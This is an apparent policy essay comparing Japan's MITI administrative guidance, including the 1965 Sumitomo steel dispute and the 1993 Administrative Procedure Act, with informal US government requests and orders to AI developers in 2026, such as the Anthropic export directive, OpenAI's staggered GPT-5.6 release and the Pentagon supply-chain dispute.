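An AI oversight agency would also find out about its mistakes later than MITI did. The YS-11's losses showed up in the accounts within a few years, and empty petrochemical plants were easy to see. A year without an AI disaster might mean that the agency did its job, that the models weren't dangerous, or that everyone was lucky, so officials could repeat the same mistake for years while their record looked perfect.

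Growth figures also can't show whether companies would accept an unwelcome request. Better evidence would come from cases where MITI asked companies to give up something they wanted and there is a record of what the ministry could do to them if they refused.

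## Administrative guidance in Japan

The best-known case of a company refusing a MITI request is a 1965 dispute over steel output, and scholars still disagree about who won. MITI made the request through administrative guidance. Ginsburg, in *Dismantling the "Developmental State"?*, a 2001 comparison of Japan and Korea, cites an estimate that such guidance once made up 80% of the Japanese bureaucracy's work.

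### What counts as guidance

According to Nakagawa's *Administrative Guidance* (1998), guidance has no legal force but must fall within the "duties and functions" that a statute assigns to the agency. This requirement is easy to meet because guidance needs a basis only in the statute that sets up a ministry and lists its fields of work, not in the separate statutes that authorize it to run particular programs. MITI could therefore ask steelmakers to produce less even though no law gave it control over steel output.

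With administrative guidance, an official decides what to ask and whom to ask, and the company may lawfully refuse. An order, by contrast, creates a legal duty, and officials can punish a company that disobeys. A license condition binds only companies that want the license, but a company that breaks the condition can lose the license. In a voluntary code, companies make their own promises, and no official has to ask a particular company for anything. A statute can mention guidance without making it binding. For example, the oil industry law of 1962 let MITI recommend lower prices, and Japan's 2025 AI law also provides for guidance.

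These distinctions blur when the officials who make requests also issue permits. Ginsburg describes how a company that ignored a "suggestion" to join a voluntary export agreement might find months later that it couldn't get a crucial permit for a factory in Japan.

Nakagawa thinks lawyers should pay more attention to who chose the goal that guidance serves. Sometimes officials use guidance to carry out a statute, as when they persuade a company to correct a violation without a formal proceeding. At other times they use it to pursue a policy that no legislature has approved. Nakagawa argues that lawyers have let officials make policy this way too easily, because the companies' cooperation is supposedly voluntary. A request to delay an AI model would have the same problem if no statute specified which dangers justify a delay.

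### How officials made a request

Guidance to a whole industry often started with talks between officials and its trade association. The companies might draft much of the plan, since they knew their own costs and capacity. Officials then made the request, often privately and sometimes only by word of mouth.

A request to cut output required dividing the cut among the companies, usually according to their past production. This suited established companies and hurt any company that had just built a new plant. In cotton spinning, MITI allocated foreign currency for raw cotton according to how many spindles each company had registered with the government.

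Officials also had to check what companies did. If a company produced too much in one quarter, officials could reduce its allocation for the next. In the cotton industry, the law prohibited spinning on unregistered spindles, but Miwa and Ramseyer report that MITI never effectively enforced the ban. With checks this weak, hundreds of tiny firms bought raw cotton on a resale market, and by 1961 they were producing nearly 15% of the industry's output.

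When a company refused, officials usually negotiated further. They could then offer better terms, threaten to withhold something or drop the request.

### What officials could withhold

MITI's leverage came from several sources, which did not all last equally long.

| Leverage | When officials had it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign currency for imports | Until 1964 | Most imports were already free of restrictions by 1963 |
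| Approval of foreign technology | Until the late 1960s and 1970s, when Japan opened up in stages | No hold over companies that needed no foreign technology |
| Japan Development Bank loans | Throughout the high-growth years | Over a third of lending in the 1960s went to shipping |
| Tax relief | Throughout the high-growth years | The Ministry of Finance controlled some of it |
| Permits for oil refineries | From 1962 | Covered one industry |
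| Permits to import coal | Still in force in 1965 | Steelmakers could import pig iron without permission |

Reliance on bank loans made companies more vulnerable to all of these. A company with little capital of its own has to keep paying interest while a factory stands idle waiting for a permit, and any loss uses up a larger share of that capital. Suppose a delay costs a company 5% of its assets. If its own capital equals 66% of its assets, as was typical before the war, the loss uses up about 8% of that capital. At the 1972 average of 16%, it uses up 31%, and the company's bank might hesitate to renew its loans.

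MITI did not have to control the banks for this to work. Miwa and Ramseyer may be right that banks judged risks for themselves, but a bank would then have had to consider whether the borrower was about to lose its import permits. A company that relied mainly on its own money could wait much longer.

### Sumitomo Metals, 1965

Demand for steel fell in early 1965, and Japan's six major producers discussed cutting output together. On July 12 their presidents agreed to limit July–September production to 90% of its rate between October 1964 and March 1965. One of the six, Sumitomo Metals, wanted a bigger share but accepted the limit as an emergency measure.

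A private agreement would not have bound the companies and could have led to criminal charges under antitrust law. The law also allowed "depression cartels", which removed the criminal risk but were not binding either. According to Miwa and Ramseyer, who reconstruct the dispute from newspapers of the time, the companies therefore asked MITI to endorse their plan. The legal scholar Frank Upham gives officials a larger role in a 1987 book that Miwa and Ramseyer criticize. He writes that an industry committee decided in May that a cut was necessary, and that by the end of June a MITI bureau had asked the trade association to organize one.

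Sumitomo had invested heavily in new equipment and exported more than the others, so it wanted a quota that left out exports. It negotiated through the summer without success and announced in November that it would no longer cooperate. MITI told it to cut production anyway. On November 19 MITI's vice-minister, Sahashi Shigeru, said the ministry would use its legal powers to limit Sumitomo's imports of coking coal, which steelmakers use in their blast furnaces. Sumitomo threatened to sue.

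MITI's threat to restrict Sumitomo's coal was weaker than it sounded. Sumitomo had two months' supply in stock and planned to produce about 10% more than its quota. If MITI had supplied only enough coal for the quota, the stock would have covered the extra production for about 20 months (2 ÷ 0.1). To exhaust the stock in six months, MITI would have had to supply a third less coal than Sumitomo was using. Sumitomo said it would import pig iron in that case.

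MITI ended up giving Sumitomo all the coal it needed for its quota but none for the extra steel. Some accounts say the ministry carried out its threat, which is true only in this limited sense.

The two sides reached a deal in mid-January 1966. From October to December, Sumitomo had produced 88,000 tons more than its allocation and had exported 55,000 of them. The industry disregarded the exports and reduced the company's next allocation by the remaining 33,000 tons.

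Johnson considered this a victory for MITI, although he noted that Sumitomo also got a larger export quota. Upham agreed. He described Sumitomo's president visiting rival steelmakers in December to promise cooperation, and he thought the ministry's concessions were minor. Miwa and Ramseyer say Sumitomo won, because it had supported a domestic cartel all along and now had its exports excluded. They add that in August 1966, when demand had recovered, the company's president said it would not comply if the industry extended the limits into October. Within a week, MITI decided to end them on August 31, a month early.

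The January deal looks like a compromise that favored Sumitomo. The company got the exemption it had wanted since July, but it returned to the scheme and accepted a penalty for its extra domestic sales. The events of August are better evidence for Miwa and Ramseyer's view, because Sumitomo openly said it would refuse and MITI gave way.

Miwa and Ramseyer also say that, to their knowledge, MITI had never before 1965 even threatened to use its foreign currency and trade powers to enforce an unrelated request. Companies might have obeyed without an explicit threat, so this alone doesn't prove the ministry was weak. Cases where companies refused are more informative. At about the same time as the steel dispute, the oil refiner Idemitsu rejected a production limit. MITI had more formal power over refiners than over steelmakers, but it only pleaded and negotiated, and by September 1966 it had abandoned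 the limit.

Both refusals came after Japan had freed most imports, so they are weak evidence about MITI's power in the 1950s, when it held up Sony's foreign currency for months. Johnson also says open revolts by companies were rare.

### When a company complies

A simple rule helps explain why the same company might accept one request and refuse another. It complies if

C < pS + F

Here C is what complying costs the company, p is the probability that officials will punish a refusal, and S is what the punishment would cost it. F is the value of staying in the officials' favor, which can bring quick answers to later applications. The table applies the rule to a steelmaker, with invented numbers in millions of yen.

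| Situation | C | p | S | F | pS + F | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955: it needs foreign currency for new machines | 100 | 0.5 | 300 | 40 | 190 | Complies |
| November 1965: it has coal in stock and can import pig iron | 100 | 0.3 | 100 | 40 | 70 | Refuses |
| January 1966: MITI exempts exports | 50 | 0.3 | 100 | 40 | 70 | Complies |
| August 1966: demand has recovered, so idle capacity costs more | 90 | 0.3 | 100 | 40 | 70 | Refuses |

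Only the cost of complying changed between November and January. On this account, MITI got its deal by asking for less, without strengthening its threat. A record of high compliance can therefore mean that officials had a lot of power, or that they were careful to ask only for what companies would accept.

The other five steelmakers wanted the cut, because lower output by all six would support prices. For them C may have been negative, provided everyone took part, so their compliance is no evidence that MITI could make a company act against its interests. C was clearly large only for Sumitomo.

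In the rule, p is the company's own estimate, so a bluff can work until somebody tests it. After Sumitomo's refusal, other companies had reason to lower their estimates. The rule also leaves out persuasion. If an official convinces a company that its product is dangerous, releasing it looks less attractive, so the company expects to lose less by complying.

For an AI developer asked to hold back a finished model, C would include lost sales and any lead lost to rivals. Officials could greatly reduce C by getting the rivals to wait too. If they couldn't, they would need a large S or F, but a developer that needs no permits or government money would have little to fear from refusing.

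### The loss of leverage

MITI lost much of its leverage within a few years. The share of Japan's imports, by volume, that were free of restrictions rose from 44% in 1960 to 92% in 1963, a year before the foreign currency budget ended. In 1980 Japan amended its foreign exchange law to make cross-border transactions "free in principle" instead of "restricted in principle", as the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2024) explains. Companies still generally had to make them through authorized banks until 1998.

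With fewer controls, both p and S fell. F was more durable, because companies still needed some permits and expected to deal with the same ministry for decades. This may be why guidance continued long after MITI had lost its strongest powers, though it depended more on what companies were willing to do.

### What the courts allowed

Companies had difficulty challenging a request in court because Japanese judges generally reviewed only formal acts that changed someone's legal rights. Miwa and Ramseyer think this mattered little, since a company could ignore the request, wait for officials to deny it a permit and then sue over the denial. Ginsburg is less optimistic about such lawsuits. Courts rarely reversed government decisions, with a reversal rate of 1.8% in 1975 and 4.4% in 1990.

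MITI lost an important court case in 1969. A Japanese group wanted to send industrial equipment to trade fairs in Beijing and Shanghai, but some of it was on a list of goods that the United States and its allies had agreed not to sell to communist countries. MITI refused an export permit. The Tokyo District Court held the refusal illegal because the law let the ministry consider only an export's direct economic effects, and American retaliation was an indirect effect. The ruling made it risky for MITI to use a power granted for one purpose to achieve another.

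Most of the later cases involved local governments. Fast-growing suburbs asked property developers to donate land or money for schools, and some withheld permits or water from those that refused. The city of Musashino, near Tokyo, refused to supply water to one developer, and in 1989 the Supreme Court upheld the mayor's criminal conviction for the refusal.

In 1985 the Supreme Court considered a case in which officials had intervened in a private conflict over a building project. According to Nakagawa, the court implied that a party to such a conflict has some obligation to society to try to cooperate with guidance. But Miwa and Ramseyer report that the court also said officials could not withhold permits from a developer that refused to cooperate, and would owe damages for any delay they caused. Officials could therefore ask a company to negotiate, but once it had clearly refused, they had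 to process its application.

The court was stricter in 1993, when it required that payments to a city under administrative guidance be completely voluntary. Nakagawa thinks the court gives officials more latitude when they are mediating a private conflict or facing an emergency that legislators did not foresee, and cites a 1984 oil cartel ruling as an example of such an emergency. An AI agency that used guidance for routine release decisions would have a weaker justification than one responding to a sudden danger.

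### The Administrative Procedure Act

Japan passed its first general law on administrative procedure in 1993, a few months after the Liberal Democratic Party lost power for the first time in 38 years. Japanese Law Translation's *Administrative Procedure Act* (1993), an English version of the law as later amended, has a separate chapter on administrative guidance.

Under Article 32, officials must stay within their agency's jurisdiction and rely solely on voluntary cooperation. They must not treat anyone worse for refusing. Under Article 33, officials who ask an applicant to change or withdraw an application can't obstruct the applicant's rights by continuing to press after it has made clear that it won't comply. Article 34 prohibits officials from pressuring a company by hinting at a permit power that the agency can't use or doesn't intend to use.

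Officials must also explain the purpose and content of a request and say who is responsible for it. If the request is oral, the recipient can usually ask for it in writing. Under the current text, an official who mentions a permit power must also identify the legal provision behind it and explain why it applies. When an agency gives several companies guidance with a common aim, Article 36 requires it to draw up guidelines in advance and normally publish them.

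The Act has large exceptions. Officials can decline to put a request in writing, or to publish guidelines, in cases of "extraordinary administrative inconvenience". None of the rules on guidance apply to local governments, whose requests had led to most of the court cases. They also don't apply to guidance expressly meant to collect information that officials need for their work. Much AI oversight means asking for test results, incident reports and access to models, so a Japanese agency could make many of its most important requests without giving the company these protections.

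Ginsburg considers the Act mostly a restatement of existing law and its early effect marginal. Keidanren, Japan's big-business association, set up a hotline for companies to report violations. The hotline received 72 complaints in its first year, but only five companies took theirs further. In one case, MITI refused to let a gas company expand its sales area. The company pointed out that MITI had no legal reason to refuse, and MITI backed down after the complaint attracted publicity.

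Few complaints could mean that officials were obeying the Act or that companies feared losing the ministry's favor. The Act aims to make retaliation illegal, which should bring p close to zero. It can do less about F, because a company can seldom prove that officials deliberately delayed answering its last application. Duck (1995), in *Now That the Fog Has Lifted*, was more hopeful, calling the Act a positive first step and expecting it to have more effect as companies grew more confident and ministries lost influence.

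### Speed, fit and secrecy

The main arguments for guidance are that it is quick and adaptable. Ginsburg mentions an Asian Development Bank report that argued Japan needed guidance during its high-growth years because formal rules could not keep up with economic change. The steel dispute partly supports this. The companies took months to agree on a cut, but MITI and the industry worked out a special arrangement for exports in about six weeks, and MITI decided to end the limits within days of Sumitomo's second refusal. Officials also save money when they can settle a matter by talking, and Miwa and Ramseyer point out that regulators in most rich countries do this.

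But the lack of procedure that makes guidance quick also makes it hard to supervise. If officials make a request orally and the company agrees, there may be no document for others to examine. Ginsburg expects agencies to choose informal methods for their most sensitive and controversial work, because courts are most likely to disagree with them there. A company that objects also has no simple way to appeal. It must refuse and risk punishment while it waits for a formal decision it can challenge.

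Outsiders are in a worse position than the companies that receive guidance. When steelmakers cut output to support prices, their customers paid more but had no part in the agreement. Japanese rules on who may sue also kept citizens' groups from challenging most guidance. Under a similar system, an AI developer could refuse a request it found too demanding, but people endangered by its model could not challenge a request that was too weak, and they might never learn of it.

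## Informal government requests to AI developers in the United States

In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of a new model, GPT-5.6, and the company agreed although no law required it to. The request is the closest American counterpart so far to MITI's administrative guidance. News of it came less than two weeks after the government ordered another developer, Anthropic, to cut off foreign users of its two newest models.

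### Testing agreements and the June order

On August 29, 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed memoranda of understanding on model testing with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to major new models before and after their release and planned to suggest safety improvements. When three more companies signed agreements in May 2026, CAISI also renegotiated the first two to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives. NIST describes the office as industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings.

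None of this let officials influence when developers released a model. The first step toward that influence was Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

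The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A company could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the company and officials would choose together. The order sets no time limit on the period when only those partners have the model.

Industry had input on these terms. A draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Tech Policy Press reports that some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. Both the draft and the final order rule that out, since neither authorizes a mandatory license or any other approval before release. The White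 House said in a social media post that it was not conducting oversight of AI models (Daily, Halse and colleagues, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, 2026).

### An order to Anthropic and a request to OpenAI

Ten days later, on June 12, the government sent Anthropic a binding export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 was on sale to the public, and Mythos 5 was a more capable model for cybersecurity work. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive the first known American use of export control powers of this kind.

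Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. According to the company, a demonstration it reviewed turned up a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It said it supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. It also said it had worked with US officials for weeks before the launch to test the safeguards, but this cooperation did not protect it from a sudden order.

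The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day. It had let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again the week before. DW reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Officials used a formal order to obtain promises that no published rule required.

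On June 24, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of partners and would be "approving access customer by customer". Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, traces the request to conversations with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. She describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

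The limited preview began on June 26 with about 20 partners. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) explain in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI shared the names of customers and the government gave feedback. OpenAI said publicly that it was acting at the government's request and that such a process should not become the long-term default. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* that the Commerce Department had cleared a wide release by July 8, so the restricted period lasted about twelve days.

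OpenAI may not have given up much. Roytburg and Nolan report that the company planned two more weeks of human testing before the general launch, about as long as the government held the model back. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have done that testing without the request. If it would have, the main effects of the request were to make the delay public and add a list of approved customers.

### From single requests to an unpublished framework

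Officials then tried to turn the episode into routine practice. In early July the government was negotiating voluntary standards with developers on benchmarks, timelines and who could use new models at home and abroad, according to Stan's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026). On July 17 CNBC reported that the administration was now dictating which organizations could use certain models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as summarized in Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026). Anthropic had itself chosen the users of its Mythos cybersecurity model through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had run a similar initiative called Daybreak. Both partner lists now needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed.

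Both descriptions could be accurate, since a company may be free to stay out of a program but have no say over the partner list once it joins. Whether joining was really voluntary depends on what would have happened to a company that declined, and neither developer is known to have declined.

The White House finalized its testing framework in August, about when the order required, but CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. That month the president asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under the voluntary accord. ABC News noted in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor whether the companies followed the accord.

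Control of the testing office also moved closer to the White House. On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would answer to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, who run the two White House offices that had asked OpenAI to stagger its release. According to the report, Lutnick had invited both to help manage the testing office six months earlier, before the June requests.

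In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November, two former officials said CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared this could politicize the findings, while others thought it might bring the small office more influence and money. Congress had been asking since August why CAISI had stopped publishing its test reports. The office that measures the danger was therefore coming under the same officials who negotiate with the companies, and outsiders could no longer compare its findings with the government's requests to those companies.

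### How closely this resembles guidance

The June request to OpenAI has the main features of administrative guidance. Officials chose what to request and from whom. OpenAI had no legal duty to agree, and the two sides settled the details in private conversations. The timing also fits the usual argument for guidance, because the framework officials were supposed to use did not yet exist.

The testing agreements are a weaker match because they are standing arrangements that companies signed, closer to a voluntary code in which each side knows roughly what to expect. The directive to Anthropic was an order, but it belongs in the comparison mainly because it showed other developers what officials could do, much as MITI's powers over imports gave weight to its requests.

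The American officials lacked MITI's settled position. A Japanese steelmaker dealt with one ministry for decades and could guess how it would behave. In the summer of 2026, an American developer might hear from the Commerce Department, the NSA or either of the two White House offices, and it couldn't be sure that pleasing one would help it with another. Stan describes months of infighting before the president signed the order. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) concluded that the government's role before a release was still unsettled, which left companies with ad hoc rules.

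The requests also went to companies one at a time. MITI's production cuts covered a whole industry, so a steelmaker that complied knew its main rivals had received the same request. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 without any public assurance that Google or xAI would wait. The voluntary standards under discussion in July might have solved this problem, but a company can't easily check whether its rivals are following an unpublished framework.

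The rules on written requests and published guidelines in Japan's Administrative Procedure Act would have required more openness. American law has no general set of rules on informal requests. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has argued that the United States has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, without consistent rules or public transparency. Other critics whom Roytburg and Nolan cite warn that officials could use such a system to favor some companies, and that the others would have nowhere to appeal.

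### What American officials can withhold

The executive order does not penalize developers that stay out of the framework. But *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a law firm memo by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), warns that they might find it harder to win government contracts, get early access to federal cybersecurity resources or become trusted partners for other developers' models. Officials also have stronger tools that the order does not mention.

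| Leverage | What officials could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on models | Bar foreign nationals from a model, which may force the company to take it offline | Officials can't recall weights that a company has already published |
| Supply-chain designation | Keep a company's products out of military work | Two courts have reached different results |
| Government contracts | Buy from a rival | Small part of the largest developers' revenue |
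| Classified tests and intelligence | Share results and warnings, or keep them back | Developers can run many tests themselves |
| Chips | Refuse licenses to export chips to data centers abroad | Developers don't need a license to buy chips for use at home |
| Power and permits | Speed up or slow down federal approvals | States, local governments and utilities make many of the decisions |

Of these, the export directive is the closest to MITI's control of foreign currency, because it can interrupt a company's main business at once. It is stronger in one respect, because a company that sells access to a model over the internet has no stock to draw on, and its service stops the same evening. Sumitomo Metals had two months of coal in stock when MITI threatened its imports.

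The directive is also hard to use in a measured way. MITI could cut a company's coal allocation by a few percent, whereas the June 12 order withdrew two products worldwide, including from American hospitals, banks and software firms that had done nothing wrong. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the recalled model. Issuing such orders every month would anger many voters and businesses. This gives a developer with many customers some protection, although it could also lose those customers if an order were issued.

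Money gives officials much less leverage. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion from investors and that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year. Even if paid out in a single year, the full contract would have been about 1.4% of that revenue. MITI dealt with companies that depended on bank loans and might not survive a long dispute. The largest AI developers also need outside money, because training is expensive, but they get it from investors whom the government does not direct.

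MITI could ration foreign currency because every importer had to apply to it. Chips and electricity are similarly scarce for AI developers, but no American agency allocates chips to domestic buyers. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can require companies to put government orders first, and a government could try to stretch this power to steer computing capacity. Data center permits take years and affect future facilities, so they would be of little use to an official who wants a model held back next week.

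### A one-month delay

The compliance rule from the steel dispute, C < pS + F, shows how these tools might work together. Suppose officials ask a developer to delay a model for a month. C is the profit and market position the developer would lose by waiting, and S is the damage from an order that took its products offline for a few weeks. As before, p is the developer's estimate of the chance of punishment, and F is the value of good relations with officials. The figures below are invented, with dollar amounts in millions.

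| Situation | C | p | S | F | pS + F | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials have never used an export order on a model | 400 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 50 | 100 | Refuses |
| They have just used one on a rival | 400 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 50 | 350 | Refuses |
| As above, but the developer had planned two more weeks of testing anyway | 200 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 50 | 350 | Complies |
| As in the second row, but the main rivals wait too | 150 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 50 | 350 | Complies |
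| Testing is planned, but a court has limited the use of such orders | 200 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 50 | 150 | Refuses |

In the second row, the threat is real but slightly too weak to make the developer comply. It would comply if it thought the chance of punishment was above 35%. Officials can get it to comply by strengthening the threat or by reducing what it loses by delaying, and the fourth row suggests that getting rivals to wait helps a lot.

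Developers are also less likely to accept longer delays. If each day costs the same, a twelve-day delay costs 160, and a developer that expects punishment with a probability of 0.3 accepts it. Ninety days, the limit in the May draft, would cost 1,200. The developer would refuse that even if it were certain of punishment, because pS + F could not exceed 1,050. Real costs probably rise faster as the delay gets longer, since a short wait may lose few customers while a long one lets a rival take the lead, and this makes long delays even harder to obtain by request.

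Altman's explanation fits the rule. The Information reports that he told staff the staggered launch was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. Refusing would have looked risky because Anthropic's models were offline for reasons Anthropic said it did not fully understand. But the directive to Anthropic was not a punishment for refusing a known request to delay a launch, so it is weaker evidence about p than it may have seemed to OpenAI at the time.

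### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The one well-documented case of an AI developer refusing the US government concerned the terms of military use, not a release date. In early 2026, when Anthropic's Claude was already running on classified military systems, the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) asked its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

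The Pentagon argued that Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful operations. Officials said they had no plans for either of the uses Anthropic feared. Anthropic answered that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons on their own, and that surveillance law did not yet account for what AI can infer from data the government may legally buy.

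Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the evening of Friday, February 27 to agree. In a public statement on February 26, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the Pentagon had threatened to drop Claude, to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to remove the exceptions. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company as a danger and the other its product as essential. Anthropic refused to agree despite these threats.

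On the day of the deadline, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The company replied that the law applied only to the use of Claude in military contracts. That night OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified systems, and the Pentagon was able to punish Anthropic partly because it had another supplier available.

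Officials relied on two laws for the designation, so Anthropic sued in two courts in March. In the federal district court in San Francisco, it argued that the government was punishing it for its public stance. Judge Rita Lin provisionally agreed and suspended the measures on March 26, calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". The federal appeals court in Washington hears challenges under the second law. In April, it declined to suspend the designation under that law while it considered the case.

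The final rulings split the same way. In August the California court found that the designation before it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 the appeals court upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The government feared that a supplier with strong views about how its product was used might change or disable it at a bad moment. Anthropic said it could not alter or switch off a model already running on the military's classified systems. On October 13 it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

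The appeals court's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic, because every developer trains its models and can influence how they behave. The Pentagon could use the same argument against any supplier that displeases it. In 1969 a Tokyo court stopped MITI from using export permits for a purpose the law did not mention. The American dispute raised a similar question, whether officials were using a law about sabotage to get their way on contract terms. So far the answer has depended on which law and which court were involved.

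In terms of the compliance rule, Anthropic refused when p was close to 1. It evidently saw very strong reasons not to give in, and not all of them were commercial. A developer that has built its reputation on safety could lose staff and customers by dropping limits it has publicly defended. Such a company might be unusually cooperative when officials ask it to be more careful, since it would agree with the aim, but it may be the hardest to persuade to be less careful.

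The case also shows that a developer can refuse the government and survive. Anthropic lost military business but kept its commercial customers, and by June it had released new models. But few companies would want to fight two lawsuits against the government for most of a year. Smaller developers that saw the dispute had reason to raise their estimates of both p and S.

### The law on informal pressure

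The Constitution limits informal pressure most clearly when officials use it against speech. The basic case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island state commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban books, but it thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer would then visit to ask what they had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books and returned unsold copies. Four publishers sued, and the Supreme Court held that the system amounted to unconstitutional censorship, reasoning that people do not lightly ignore veiled threats from officials.

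Much of the commission's method resembled MITI's, including its use of polite requests with government power behind them. The method was unlawful because it aimed to suppress books without the safeguards of a trial. The Court did not forbid officials from advising companies or making requests of them.

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerned government pressure applied through a third party. New York's insurance and banking regulator, Maria Vullo, had allegedly told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticize a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not use the threat of enforcement to punish or suppress its speech. To tell persuasion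 from coercion, courts look at the wording and tone of the request, whether the official has power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

By those standards, the request to OpenAI is hard to classify. In its public account, OpenAI describes cooperation and mentions no threat. But the administration had just shown that it could take a developer's models offline. This had been in the news that week, so officials would not have needed to mention it to put pressure on OpenAI. The Information described the staggered release as part of a new normal after the showdown with Anthropic.

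People other than the company that receives an informal request have a harder time challenging it in court. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued over alleged pressure by federal officials on platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they had no standing to sue, because they had not shown that the officials caused particular removals or were likely to cause more. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts and had been doing so before the pressure began.

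A customer who wanted GPT-5.6 in June would have had better evidence than the users in *Murthy*, because OpenAI publicly attributed the limited preview to the government. But the restriction ended after about twelve days, long before a court could have ruled. The customer would also have had to show that the government coerced OpenAI into the restriction, and the company's statements suggest that it agreed to it.

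### Requests about release and requests about speech

Whether these cases apply to AI releases depends partly on whether releasing a model is speech. *Junger v. Daley* (2000) gives some support to the idea that it is. The case involved a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online, which export rules restricted. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that judges must consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

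Model weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code, because nobody can read billions of numbers to learn what their author thinks. A model's answers are more like ordinary speech, and its developer makes many choices about what they contain. A request to delay a model because it can break into computer networks concerns what the model does, and the government could defend it much as it would limits on any dangerous product. *Bantam Books* would therefore be a weak precedent against such a request, even if officials had made threats.

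The same delay would directly raise the issue in *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* if officials wanted the model to stop criticizing the president, or if they left a newspaper off the list of trusted partners because of its coverage. In private negotiations, the two kinds of request can be difficult to tell apart. Lutnick's wish for "alignment" with American interests could refer to hacking safeguards or to something much broader, and the public can't tell which without seeing the request.

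A company has fewer ways to challenge a request that has nothing to do with speech. American courts usually review only agency decisions that have legal consequences, and a request has none. Japanese companies that received guidance were in a similar position. The executive order expressly creates no rights enforceable against the government. Even an export order is hard to contest, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from most of the ordinary judicial review of agencies. A developer could still bring constitutional claims, but its product would be offline when it filed them.

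## Expert officials and their ties to firms

Officials need to understand an AI developer's models to judge whether it has met a request, but most people with that understanding work for the developers. MITI had a similar problem with steel and petrochemicals. It recruited able graduates who knew little about industry, kept them for about thirty years, and relied on companies to teach them much of what they needed to know.

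### The examination and the career

Future senior officials entered through the higher civil service examination. According to Koh's *Japan's Administrative Elite*, candidates first answered 120 multiple-choice questions, half on general knowledge and reasoning and half on their own field. This stage eliminated at least nine out of ten. The rest wrote essays and had a short interview.

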